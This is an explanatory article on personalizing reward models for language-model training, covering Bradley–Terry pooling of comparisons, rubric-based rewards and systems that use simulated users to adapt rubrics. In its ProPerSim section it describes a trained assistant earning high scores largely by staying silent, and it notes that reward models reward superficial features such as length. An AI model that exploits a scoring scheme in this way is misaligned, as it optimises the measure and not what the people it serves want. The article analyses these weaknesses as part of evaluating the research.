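# Inferring Individual Preferences from General Rubrics with Simulated Users

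## Reward models, rubrics and users who disagree

A reward model gives an AI system's answer a numerical score that stands in for the judgement of the people who will read it. Developers use reward models to train chatbots and other language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

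Most reward models apply one standard to everybody, though some people want a three-sentence answer and others want every step. Research on personal rewards tries to give each user their own standard. One approach starts with a rubric (a written list of criteria for a good answer), has a language model simulate a particular person, and uses that simulated user to adapt the rubric to them. The reasons for using such an indirect method begin with how an ordinary reward model handles disagreement among its users.

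### Learning a score from comparisons

The raw material is a large set of pairwise comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, illustrate this with the prompt "Please suggest a drink", where one answer recommends coffee and the other tea. To turn such choices into scores, developers nearly always assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by their head-to-head results:

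P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and the logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it.

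A neural network computes r from the text of the prompt and the answer. For each comparison, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the network scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss, which yields the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

The formula doesn't record who made each choice. Comparisons from many labellers go into one pool, and when two labellers disagree about the same pair, the model has to treat the disagreement as noise. Such disagreement is common even among trained labellers. Xiao and colleagues cite rates of 37% and 23% from two earlier RLHF projects.

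### Sixty against forty

If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, and every user always chooses accordingly, the short answer wins 60% of the comparisons in the pooled data. The reward model's loss is smallest when its predicted probability equals that share, so σ(gap) = 0.6 and the gap between the two scores is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The model then matches the pooled share exactly, and a million more comparisons from the same population would not change the gap.

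If a policy writes a short answer with probability p, its expected reward is r(long) + 0.41p, which is highest at p = 1. A policy that maximises this reward therefore always writes short answers, and 40% of users always get the answer they like less. Xiao and colleagues reach the same result for a split of 51% to 49%.

A gap of 0.41 could also have come from a population in which every user has the same mild taste for brevity and picks the short answer six times in ten. A policy of short answers is sensible for those users, but the pooled data look identical in both cases. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) attribute this problem to the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for noise around one shared taste but not for several distinct tastes. They also use the example of a population split between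 users who prefer detailed answers and users who prefer concise ones.

In practice, developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy drifts away from a reference model, usually the same language model before RLHF, and a coefficient β sets its strength. Under this penalty, the best policy takes the reference model's odds of writing a short answer and multiplies them by e^(gap/β). If the reference model writes short and long answers equally often and β is 1, the policy writes short answers exactly 60% of the time. With β at 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the policy writes short answers 98% of the time. The reference model's bias also carries over. If it already wrote short answers 80% of the time, the policy would write them 86% of the time even with β at 1. Xiao and colleagues build their main argument on this inherited bias. They show that in extreme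 cases the minority's answer almost disappears, even when the reward model represents human preferences without error. They propose a different penalty, under which the policy reproduces the proportions in the reward model.

Matching the proportions of a population's preferences does little for the individual user. If 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones, a policy that writes short answers at random 60% of the time gives a user the wrong length in 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases. Always writing short answers is wrong in 40% of cases, and doing better than that requires knowing something about the person asking. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat representing a population's disagreement and fitting answers to one person as related but separate aims, and warn that success at one does not imply success at the other.

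When there are more than two possible answers, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by Borda count, a measure from voting theory equal to the average probability that an answer beats each alternative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs. A Borda count measures how often an answer wins, but not how much is at stake for the people who wanted something else. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather see other content than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to offer less of it. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students lose the information they need to work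 out whether they can afford college.

### Written criteria as a reward

Developers at first used rubrics to train language models for reasons that had little to do with disagreement between users. For mathematics and programming, they can often do without a learned reward model, because a program can compare the result with a known answer or run the code against tests. No such check exists for medical advice or an essay. Reward models trained on comparisons can score these answers, but as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*, they tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting, and they need a great many comparisons. A rubric is a middle way between automatic checks and learned reward models. It splits the vague question of whether an answer is good into smaller ones that are easier to check.

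Formally, a rubric is a set of criteria, each with a weight. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the reward as a weighted sum:

reward(x, y) = w₁·s₁(x, y) + w₂·s₂(x, y) + … + w_K·s_K(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, w_k the weight of criterion k and s_k the answer's score on it. The scores usually come from an LLM judge, a language model that reads the answer and decides whether it meets the criterion. Gunjal and colleagues score each criterion 0 or 1 and divide the sum by the total weight. Their weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Take a medical answer that has to name the likely diagnosis (essential), tell the patient when to seek urgent care (important) and explain the mechanism (optional). If it does everything except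 mention urgent care, it scores 1.3/2.0 = 0.65, and anyone can see which line cost it the rest.

A rubric score still depends on the judge that assigns it. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), research on rubric rewards has generally treated the judge as a fixed technical detail, usually a single model.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the idea by training a small language model and evaluating it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. On 1,000 held-out conversations, a model trained on a judge's mark out of ten scored 23.9%, while a model whose judge also saw a rubric for each prompt scored 35.9%. The second judge still gave one overall mark. Adding up weighted scores for each criterion is easier to inspect, but they found it could be brittle. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt, because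 it missed what individual prompts required. When a language model wrote the rubrics without seeing an expert's reference answer, the trained model's score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, about the same as a model whose judge had the reference answer but no rubric.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Alibaba, describes a current system, OpenRS, that goes further in fitting criteria to the case. It gives a written "meta-rubric", a guideline for writing rubrics, to an ordinary language model with no special training as a judge. For each pair of answers, the judge lists the differences between them and then writes weighted criteria that bear on those differences. On each criterion it scores the first answer against the second from −2 (clearly worse) to 2 (clearly better), and a separate program takes the weighted average. If answer A is slightly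 worse than B on a criterion of weight 3 and clearly better on one of weight 1, its score is (−3 + 2)/4 = −0.25. Separate automatic checks add or subtract points for things like word limits. During training, the system compares each new answer with one reference answer drawn from the same batch, so every answer gets its own score.

In its developers' own evaluation, OpenRS picked the better answer more often than any conventional reward model they compared it with, averaging 89.4 against 84.3 over four benchmarks. Its judge was far larger than the reward model in that comparison, but OpenRS still led by 82.6 to 77.6 when both sides used the same 8-billion-parameter model. Training a policy on OpenRS produced a smaller gain, with an average of 71.3 over five tests against 68.4 with a conventional reward model, and most of that difference comes from a single test.

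When users disagree, a written rubric can still reflect the majority's preferences. OpenRS's meta-rubric came from an automated search that added, deleted and changed criteria, and kept the versions whose verdicts agreed most often with about 2,000 pooled human preference labels. If 60% of those labels favoured brevity and 40% favoured detail, a meta-rubric that favours brevity would agree with more of them, so the search would keep it. A shared rubric may also hide disagreement in the preference data itself. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) criticise existing preference datasets for relying on rigid rubrics that "wash away heterogeneity". But a written rubric does make the standard visible, so a user who wants long answers can find a line that favours short ones and object to it.

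### Numbers for each user, or a text

Other methods personalize rewards without written criteria by learning a vector or a set of weights for each user. In Variational Preference Learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, one network estimates a hidden vector from a few of a user's past comparisons, and the reward model scores answers using that vector. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, uses an idea from psychology and gives each user an "ideal point" in a space of possible answers, so that the user prefers whichever answer is nearer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted mixture of a few prototypes that all users share. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler form, learning a small set of basic reward functions for the whole population and describing user i by weights over them, so that r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y). In the 60/40 example, one basic reward might rise with brevity and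 another with detail, and each user's weights would determine how much each one counts. For a new user, the system keeps the basic rewards fixed and fits only the weights. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough for that.

Ten comparisons is very little data, so the case for written rubrics rests more on legibility than on how little they need. Freedman, who builds on the weights approach, grants that the basic rewards it learns are "not inherently interpretable". A user can cross out "prefers answers under 100 words" but can do nothing with a weight of 0.37 on the fourth function. A written rubric can also start from just one sentence by the user, since the judge already understands ordinary language. The numerical methods first need a large collection of comparisons from many identified users to learn the part that everyone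 shares. In a preliminary experiment for *P-GenRM* (2026), a system that derives a scoring rubric from a user's history, scoring was more accurate with criteria the user had stated outright than with the history alone.

Bose and colleagues argue that preferences are hard to put into words and that users would struggle to say what weights they want. A user may be annoyed by an answer without knowing which criterion it failed. If they are right, users can't simply write their own rubrics, and a system has to infer them.

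Researchers propose simulated users to address this problem. A general rubric takes little work because a developer writes it once and applies it to everyone. The developer can't see a person's own standard directly and has only a user record, which contains some choices and ratings, old conversations, and perhaps some writing. Even in Shan and Shao's formal framework, where a system writes a new rubric for each case, the rubric depends on the prompt, the subject and the language, but not on the user. To simulate a user, the developer gives a language model a description of the person, or the record itself, and instructs it to judge as that person would.

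Several systems already work this way. *ProPerSim* (2025), on home assistants, turns general criteria into a first-person template with blanks to fill in for each persona. In *PREFINE* (2025), a simulated critic built from one reader's past evaluations of stories comments on new drafts using a rubric made for that reader. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), on role-playing chatbots, scores the same answers with both a generic rubric and a personal one drawn from the user's data. Simulated users are attractive because they can answer far more questions than a real person would. But each answer is a language model's guess about a person, and a rubric derived from those guesses can't describe the person more accurately than the guesses do.

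## Turning a general rubric into a personal one

A developer who knows what a user wants must still write it into the general rubric, and there are four ways to do so. The developer can choose which criteria apply, change their weights, redefine their score levels (what earns a high or low score on a criterion), or add criteria that the rubric lacks. A system's choice among these changes determines which tastes it can represent.

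### Choosing and reweighting criteria

For example, a general rubric might have four criteria. An LLM judge scores two answers to the same question from 0 to 1 on each criterion.

| | Correctness | Brevity | Warmth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

With equal weights of 0.25, B wins by 0.675 to 0.60. A user in a hurry might put 0.4 on correctness, 0.4 on brevity and 0.1 on each of the others, and then A wins by 0.78 to 0.63. A student who wants to understand the subject might swap the weights on brevity and depth, and then B wins by 0.81 to 0.60. The judge's scores are the same in all three cases, so one round of judging can serve any number of users.

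Subtracting B's total from A's shows what decides the matter:

A − B = 0.6 × (weight on brevity) − 0.3 × (weight on warmth) − 0.6 × (weight on depth)

Correctness doesn't affect the choice because both answers score 0.9 on it. A scores higher overall whenever the weight on brevity exceeds the weight on depth plus half the weight on warmth. The weights therefore needn't be exact. A system that guessed 0.3 for the hurried user's brevity weight and 0.15 each for warmth and depth would still pick A.

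Choosing criteria is the extreme case of reweighting, in which some weights are set to zero. *PREF* (2025), a method for evaluating personalized text, reweights or reorders general quality factors using a person's profile, past dialogue and stated preferences.

Unrestricted reweighting can also rank a mostly wrong answer first. Suppose answer C is brief and friendly but mostly wrong, with scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. For a user with weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, C gets 0.76, ahead of A at 0.60 and B at 0.54. One remedy is a general floor, a set of criteria such as accuracy and safety that stay fixed for every user. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate a person's phone, uses a strict version. Some of its criteria check whether the agent carried out the required operations, and others check the decisions that depend on the user. An agent fully succeeds only if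 it meets all of these criteria, so it can't make up for an unfinished task by guessing the user's tastes well.

### Tastes that weights cannot express

Suppose a user learns best from worked examples, but the general rubric has no criterion for them. Two answers get identical scores on correctness, brevity, warmth and depth, but only one contains a worked example. Their totals tie whatever the weights are. If the answer without the example is slightly warmer, any positive weight on warmth favours the answer this user likes less, and a weight of zero only restores the tie. Collecting more of the user's choices would give a better estimate of the weights, but no set of weights can represent a preference for worked examples.

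The same limit applies to rewards that a system learns as numbers, such as those of LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) writes LoRe's reward for user u as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

where e(x, y) is a list of numbers representing the answer, each column of the matrix V is one shared reward direction, and w_u holds the user's weights. Let Δ be the difference between two answers' lists of numbers. If Δ is at right angles to every column of V, then ΔᵀV w_u is zero for every possible user, and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. Learned directions may cover more than a handwritten list does, but there is still a fixed number of them.

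Changing the weights also can't make a moderate amount of a quality rank highest. If three answers differ only in depth and score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on it, a positive weight ranks the deepest first, a negative weight ranks the shallowest first, and a zero weight leaves all three tied. Someone who prefers two paragraphs to either two sentences or two pages needs a rubric with redefined levels, so that moderate depth earns the top score.

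Criteria missing from a general rubric can come from several sources. In *PREFINE*, the simulated reader writes three to five of its own criteria for judging stories. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) learns criteria from texts the user has written. In *iRULER* (2026), a tool for revising drafts, real people write their own criteria and test them on samples of writing. Participants found logical flaws in their rubrics this way and made the descriptions of the score levels more precise. The paper connects this with "criteria drift", the tendency of evaluators to add, split and revise criteria as they work. If criteria keep changing, it is hard to settle the list in advance.

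### ProPerSim: one template, 32 personas

*ProPerSim* settled its list of criteria in advance. Its home assistant makes suggestions without waiting for a request, so the rubric has to cover when to speak as well as what to say. The developers first had o1, an OpenAI model, propose criteria, which they cut to ten: personalization, appropriateness, timing, interruption, feasibility, priority management, frequency, diversity, safety and privacy, and communication. Then they surveyed 353 people aged 21 to 68 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fewer than half of respondents considered diversity and interruption necessary, so the developers removed both. They merged the other eight into four dimensions: personal preference, frequency, timing, and communication and safety.

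The template has one paragraph for each of the four dimensions, with blanks for details such as the preferred number of suggestions or tone. GPT-4o filled in the blanks for each of 32 personas. A persona's profile combines high or low levels of five personality traits with age, background, interests, lifestyle, daily plans and long-term goals. GPT-4o was instructed to use numbers instead of vague words like "few" or "late", and to make each rubric unique to its persona. For example, the rubric for Francisco Lopez, a sociable customer service representative, specifies two suggestions a day in a casual and friendly tone. The rubric for Jane Lin, a travelling artist, specifies about two every three hours, in the tone of "a sharp friend with great taste".

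Turning a general rubric into a personal one mostly means redefining the score levels. Every persona has the same four criteria, each worth one point, but the conditions for earning each point differ. For example, three suggestions in an afternoon would be too many for Francisco and about right for Jane. The weights never change, so the rubric can't represent a persona who cares far more about timing than about tone.

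Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, plays the persona and does the scoring. For each dimension, it receives the persona, a record of the day so far, the current activity, the assistant's suggestion and the relevant paragraph of the personal rubric, and it returns 0 or 1. The developers first tried scores anywhere between 0 and 1, but the ratings were inconsistent. Frequency is checked twice, once for too many suggestions and once for too few, and a suggestion must pass both checks to score 1. The assistant can also stay silent, and the simulated user scores that choice the same way.

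The assistant, ProPerAssistant, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3. Every two and a half minutes of simulated time it drafts two options, and the simulated user scores both. At the end of each simulated day, the developers train the assistant to favour the higher-scoring options. Its average score rose from 2.2 out of 4 to about 3.3. A comparison assistant that had its past scores in its prompt but received no training finished at about 2.5. Scores for the trained assistant ranged from nearly 3.8 with the best persona to about 2.5 with the worst. The lowest-scoring persona had demanding and specific tastes, wanting analytical material between six and nine in the morning and reflective material after nine at night.

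The average includes the moments when the assistant said nothing, so it is higher than it would be for the suggestions alone. At first the assistant made a suggestion at every opportunity, 24 times an hour. By the end it made about six an hour and stayed silent the other 18 times. Six is still far too many for the personas, since none of the six personal rubrics printed in the paper allows more than about one an hour. But each silence can earn up to four points, and a suggestion that fails only on frequency still earns three.

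To check the scoring, three graduate students reviewed the simulated users' scores for half an hour of each persona's morning, afternoon and evening. They saw each score with the reasons given for it, judged whether it made sense for that persona, and found 90.54% of the scores reasonable. *ProPerSim* concludes that the simulated users evaluate suggestions at a level comparable to humans, but no human scored the same suggestions for comparison.

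Two opposite verdicts can both pass such a check. John Lin, another of the invented personas, is an interior designer. According to his rubric, he welcomes suggestions during creative breaks in the afternoon but not when he is focused on client work. In one sample log, the assistant makes a suggestion at 2:45 p.m. while he tidies his workspace between two rounds of work on client proposals. A simulated user could approve the timing because he is taking a break, or reject it because he is still working on a client's project. A student could reasonably accept either verdict. The 90.54% therefore measures plausibility. Measuring accuracy would require a real person with John Lin's profile to score the suggestions without seeing the model's verdicts.

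*ProPerSim* also ran into the missing-criterion problem. Personas low in openness benefited more from training than those high in openness. The developers suspect that training reinforced suggestions that had already scored well, which suits people who don't look for novelty. They propose adding a diversity or novelty objective to the rubric for highly open personas, though diversity is one of the two criteria they had removed because most survey respondents didn't consider it necessary. In ten minutes of the sample log, the assistant offers John Lin, a highly open persona, a visual layout plan, a visual checklist, a mood board and then another checklist. His rubric can penalize these suggestions for being too frequent, but not for being too similar.

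### PrefDisco: score levels around a preferred value

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) goes further in redefining score levels. It tests whether a language model can adapt its explanations to a user it has no information about. Each of a user's preferences has a preferred value and a weight. The value might be "little jargon" or "a lot of jargon", and the weight records how much jargon matters to this user compared with their other preferences. The same person can have different values for different problems. A medical student may want technical terms when revising for an exam but find them unhelpful during her own medical emergency.

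Language models write both the personas and the rubrics. For each pairing of a persona with a problem, a model lists the features of an explanation that would matter to that persona, and gives each one a preferred value and an importance from 1 to 5. It then writes score levels around the preferred value. If a user's value for "terminology complexity" is 2, meaning simple language, the levels are roughly these:

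- 1 point: highly technical jargon, far above the user's level
- 3 points: mostly accessible language with some unnecessary technical terms
- 5 points: plain language throughout

A criterion's scoring levels can penalize an answer for having too much or too little of a quality. One sample criterion, for a user with an intermediate grasp of linear algebra, gives 1 point to both a graduate-level explanation and one at the level of basic arithmetic. This can represent a user who wants moderate depth, which no choice of weights could do. For a specialist who prefers more depth, the model would write different levels, and the graduate-level explanation could earn 5 points.

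The overall score, called PrefAlign, is the usual weighted sum of the judge's scores, with weights that add up to 1.

In one published example, the persona is Le Thi Lan, a 70-year-old floral designer in Hanoi, and the problem is about the percentage of girls at a school party. Her rubric has 23 criteria, including step-by-step structure, visual aids and "gardening growth analogies". Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had no information about her, solved the problem correctly with ordinary algebra. The judge gave its answer 5 points on six criteria, 3 points on seven and 1 point on ten, for an overall score of 2.82.

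The weights have little effect on that score, which would be 2.65 if all the criteria counted equally. Eighteen of the 23 preferences have an importance of 4 or 5, so the heaviest criteria each count for 5.4% of the total, compared with 4.3% under equal weights. Almost all the personalization comes from which criteria the model chose and how it defined their levels, and those are guesses. For example, her profile mentions a balcony herb garden, but she may not want gardening analogies in a percentage problem. The judge isn't fully reliable either. It gave the answer full marks for suiting her weak algebra, although the answer set up an equation in x and cross-multiplied.

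Li and colleagues checked part of this process by having three graduate students look at 20 problems and decide whether each of 20 features was relevant to personalizing the answer. The students agreed moderately well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.463 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The paper also reports that the annotators matched the majority vote 61.5% of the time on average. That can't be right if the majority vote comes from the same three students, because at least two of three yes-or-no votes always match the majority, so the average can't fall below 66.7%. If the figure instead measures how often the model's selection matched the students', it is only modestly better than a coin toss. In either case, the students judged which features were relevant, and no real user confirmed a preferred value or a weight.

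The benchmark covers 21 models that were current in 2025, each under three conditions. In the baseline condition, the model sees only the problem. In the discovery condition, it can question a simulated user for up to five turns before answering. In the oracle condition, it receives the full list of preferences. Li and colleagues place the discovery score on a scale between the other two:

100 × (discovery − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

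A score of 0 means the questions didn't help, and 100 means the model did as well as if it had been told the preferences. The score was negative in 61 (29.0%) of the 210 combinations of 21 models and ten problem sets. In those cases, the personalized answer fitted the simulated user worse than a generic one. The models asked only about one and a half questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

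This benchmark requires correct answers for every user, separately from the PrefAlign score, and the models often failed to meet that requirement. Average accuracy was 65.2% in the baseline condition, 61.8% when the models knew the preferences (the oracle condition) and 60.1% when they had to discover them. The loss was largest on AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems, while accuracy rose on a test of common sense. Li and colleagues regard the loss as inherent to meeting personal constraints while solving a problem, but their prompt may have contributed to it. In the oracle condition, they told the models that they would be evaluated on how well the explanation matched the user's preferences and that this was their "primary goal". A prompt that put correctness first might have reduced accuracy less.

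### Adding criteria only where they help

*PrefDisco* writes new criteria for each user and problem. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, keep a shared list of criteria and add to it only where a user seems to need more. They use the rubric to train a model that takes notes on a user, not to score its answers. The model reads a long conversation history in pieces and updates its notes after each one. It then answers a question about the user from the notes alone. The only feedback is whether that answer was right, which doesn't show which of the many updates helped.

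The rubric for user u has two layers:

R_u = R_universal ∪ R_specific(u)

Both layers cover five qualities of good notes: completeness, timeliness, consistency, conciseness and relevance. The universal layer defines each quality, and the user-specific layer redefines the levels to set how strict to be and adds new criteria. One persona, Malia, often changes her mind, and her rubric treats any preference older than two conversations as out of date. Another persona, Maria, has stable preferences, and her rubric is almost the same as the universal one.

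To build the rubric, Han and colleagues have a language model compare successful and failed attempts at note-taking. Mistakes that recur across many users go into the universal layer. The model then looks at one user at a time, with the universal layer in view, and lists only the mistakes that layer doesn't cover. A coverage test leaves the user-specific layer empty if the universal one accounts for most of that user's failures. When a check appears in the rubrics of at least 40% of the personas, it moves from their user-specific layers into the universal one.

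In training, a frozen copy of the note-taking model is given the rubric and estimates how likely it would be to write each word of the notes. If a word is more likely under this copy than under the model in training, which isn't given the rubric, the word gets extra credit, but only when the notes led to a correct answer. With the paper's settings, the extra credit can't exceed 14%.

Han and colleagues use a quality gate to decide whether to train with the rubric. They compute the correlation between how strongly the rubric endorses each attempt and how well that attempt turned out. If the correlation is too low, they train without the rubric for that round. This check is more demanding than asking whether a rubric looks plausible, because it compares the rubric with outcomes. But it tests the rubric as a whole, so a useless criterion can pass if the others are good enough. The outcome is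 also a correct answer to a question, which is different from a user's satisfaction.

Han and colleagues then removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on PersonaMem, a benchmark of conversations with 20 simulated personas whose preferences change over time. The two columns show accuracy for conversation histories of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Version | Shorter histories | Longer histories |
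|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.76% | 69.45% |
| Without user-specific criteria | 70.27% | 66.01% |
| Without the quality gate | 67.03% | 62.56% |
| Without universal criteria | 66.49% | 62.96% |
| Without rubric-based credit | 62.16% | 52.81% |
| Without the coverage test | 59.63% | 52.99% |
| Without moving shared checks to the universal layer | 54.05% | 45.76% |

User-specific criteria add 6.5 points on the shorter histories and 3.4 on the longer ones, while universal criteria add 10.3 and 6.5. More surprisingly, without the coverage test, every user gets personal criteria whether they need them or not, and the result on the shorter histories is worse than training with no rubric-based credit at all. Han and colleagues blame over-personalization. Each user provides only a little evidence, so a model that has to find something distinctive about everyone will sometimes mistake noise for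 a trait. Accuracy falls even further when shared checks aren't moved into the universal layer. A check learned from one user then stays in that user's rubric, even when many others need it.

Some of these differences are based on few questions. The shorter histories come with 589 questions, and Han and colleagues trained on 423 examples drawn from the same set. If they tested only on the remaining 166, a gain of 6.5 points is about eleven questions. The longer histories have 2,727 questions, so the smaller gain of 3.4 points is the safer estimate. The finished model also works without any rubric, using the same weights for all users. Removing the personal criteria from training also lowered its accuracy on simulated users from another benchmark. So part of the benefit may come from better note-taking in general, with little adaptation to any one person.

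The gain was uneven across users. Han and colleagues divided the 20 personas into four groups, according to how often their preferences changed and how often they talked to the assistant, and compared the full method with a version that had only universal criteria. The gains were larger for personas with stable preferences than for those with changeable ones. Han and colleagues suggest that the assistant tends to make the same mistake with changeable users, keeping out-of-date notes, which the universal criteria already catch, while its mistakes with stable users are more unusual and need user-specific criteria. For personas who often changed their minds and often talked to the assistant, user-specific criteria lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. Han and colleagues think these preferences may change before enough evidence about them builds up, and that the quality gate only partly protects against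 this. The groups averaged five personas each, so one or two unusual personas could account for much of the loss.

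## Building a simulated user

A developer can build a simulated user from demographics such as age and occupation, the person's self-description, their past choices and ratings, or their past writing. The developer can put this information in the prompt of a general model or use it to train a model that imitates the person. Prompting works with a handful of examples, but training needs far more, so developers usually train one simulator on many people's records and still include the individual's record in the prompt.

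### What to tell the model about a person

Demographics are the most common information used to build simulated users. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025) analyzed 83 prompts for creating personas and found that 78 of the 150 pieces of information about the person were demographic. But knowing that someone is a 52-year-old accountant doesn't reveal whether she likes short answers. A self-description can state such preferences directly. Participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and about 1,500 people from 75 countries, wrote a sentence or two about what they most wanted from a language model. These statements cover only what each person thought to mention.

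Past choices show how a person judges, but not why. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the reasons help predict new choices. Thirty-two trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers and either picked one or said they were neutral. They then watched replays of their sessions and explained their decisions aloud. An LLM judge received up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgements and predicted that annotator's verdicts on new pairs. Its accuracy rose by up to 9.9 percentage points over a judge with no information about the annotator. The spoken reasons brought the largest gains, while logs of what the annotators had looked at, and for how long, often lowered accuracy.

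Few ordinary users will explain their choices aloud, so some systems have a language model guess the reasons.

### PREFINE: persona, rubric and critic

*PREFINE*, which adapts stories to one reader, goes further and has the model guess at the reader's psychology. A single model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, plays every role under different prompts:

1. It writes a first draft from a premise, with no information about the reader.
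2. Under a prompt to act as an expert psychologist, it turns the user record into a persona, a list of six to nine observations about the reader's personality, thinking style, emotions and motives.
3. Acting as that reader, it writes three to five criteria for a good story.
4. Still acting as the reader, it scores the draft from 1 to 10 on each criterion and suggests changes.
5. Under another prompt, it revises the draft. Steps 4 and 5 repeat up to seven times.

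The developers used two datasets with very small records. In PerDOC, a record is a reader's choice between two story plots, made on a single quality such as surprise or the ending. The six to nine observations about the reader's mind therefore rest on one choice, and most of their content has to come from the model's general associations. In PerMPST, a record is four film synopses with the reader's reviews and scores. The developers tested 955 pairings of a record with a new premise from PerDOC and 900 from PerMPST.

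LLM judges decided which stories suited the reader. For PerDOC, the developers trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads the same user record as PREFINE. It predicted real readers' choices with 63.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers showed it every pair of stories in both orders and discarded an average of 499 of the 955 comparisons because the verdict changed with the order. For PerMPST they used GPT-4o, whose scores correlated at about 0.4 with real readers' ratings. A good result from either judge may partly mean that two models drew the same conclusions from the same record.

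To see which part of the system matters, the developers tested it without the written persona, so that the simulated user worked from the raw record, and then without the rubric, so that it criticised the draft freely. They also repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Mistral-7B. The table compares the full system with each reduced version. The PerDOC figures are the share of comparisons the full system won, and the PerMPST figures are its estimated lead in underlying score, with a 95% interval.

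| Dataset and model | Against the version without a rubric | Against the version without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| PerDOC, Llama | 69% | 51% |
| PerDOC, Mistral | 66% | 79% |
| PerMPST, Llama | 0.00 (−0.16 to 0.15) | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.23) |
| PerMPST, Mistral | 0.73 (0.53 to 0.92) | 0.69 (0.48 to 0.87) |

The developers conclude that personal rubrics are "critical in driving personalization". On PerDOC with Llama, the rubric clearly helps, and adding a persona to it gains almost nothing. On PerMPST with Llama, neither adds a detectable gain, and the version with neither averaged 7.53 out of 10 against 7.49 for the full system. When tied pairs are excluded from those scores, the persona has a small advantage (58% of wins) and the rubric has none (50%). On PerDOC with Mistral, the persona matters more than the rubric, and a version with only a persona beat one with only a rubric 74% of the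 time.

The claim about rubrics therefore holds for one of the four combinations and partly for two others. PREFINE did beat Self-Refine, an earlier method that uses the same cycle of criticism and revision with a fixed general rubric, on both datasets with both models. This supports the more modest claim that some form of personal criticism seems to help, at least according to the LLM judges.

A small test with real readers supports this result. Fourteen graduate students rated and commented on the same four film synopses, which gave each student a user record. Each student then rated twelve new stories, three for each of four premises. PREFINE's stories averaged 7.82 out of 10, Self-Refine's averaged 6.70, and those by a model that simply had the record in its prompt averaged 5.39. The test didn't include the reduced versions, so it can't separate the effect of the rubric from that of the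 persona, or show that either was necessary.

The students also never read a story that PREFINE had written for someone else. If they had liked those stories just as much, the advantage would have come from better writing in general. An LLM judge rated PREFINE and Self-Refine stories similar in overall quality, which makes that explanation less likely, but swapping stories between students would have tested it directly.

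### SynthesizeMe: guesses that must predict a choice

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) checks its persona against choices that weren't used to build it, which PREFINE doesn't do. The method, SynthesizeMe, starts with about 5 to 15 of a user's choices between two chatbot answers. A language model sees one pair of answers at a time, without the user's choice, and explains which one the user might prefer and why. If the model picks the answer the user rejected, the method discards the explanation.

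A model can pick the response a user preferred for the wrong reason. Suppose a user preferred a short bulleted list to a long essay. "Likes brevity" and "likes lists" both explain the choice, and only another choice, such as one between a short paragraph and a long list, can show which is right. SynthesizeMe therefore tries ten times to explain the user's choices, using a different random subset each time, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it held back. The model then summarises these explanations as a persona. SynthesizeMe repeats the procedure with the persona included to select the most informative past choices as examples. The final prompt for the LLM judge contains the persona and these examples.

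With so few choices, bad explanations can pass by luck. A set of explanations that predicts no better than a coin flip has a 1 in 16 chance of getting four held-back choices right. Among ten such sets with independent predictions, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 48%.

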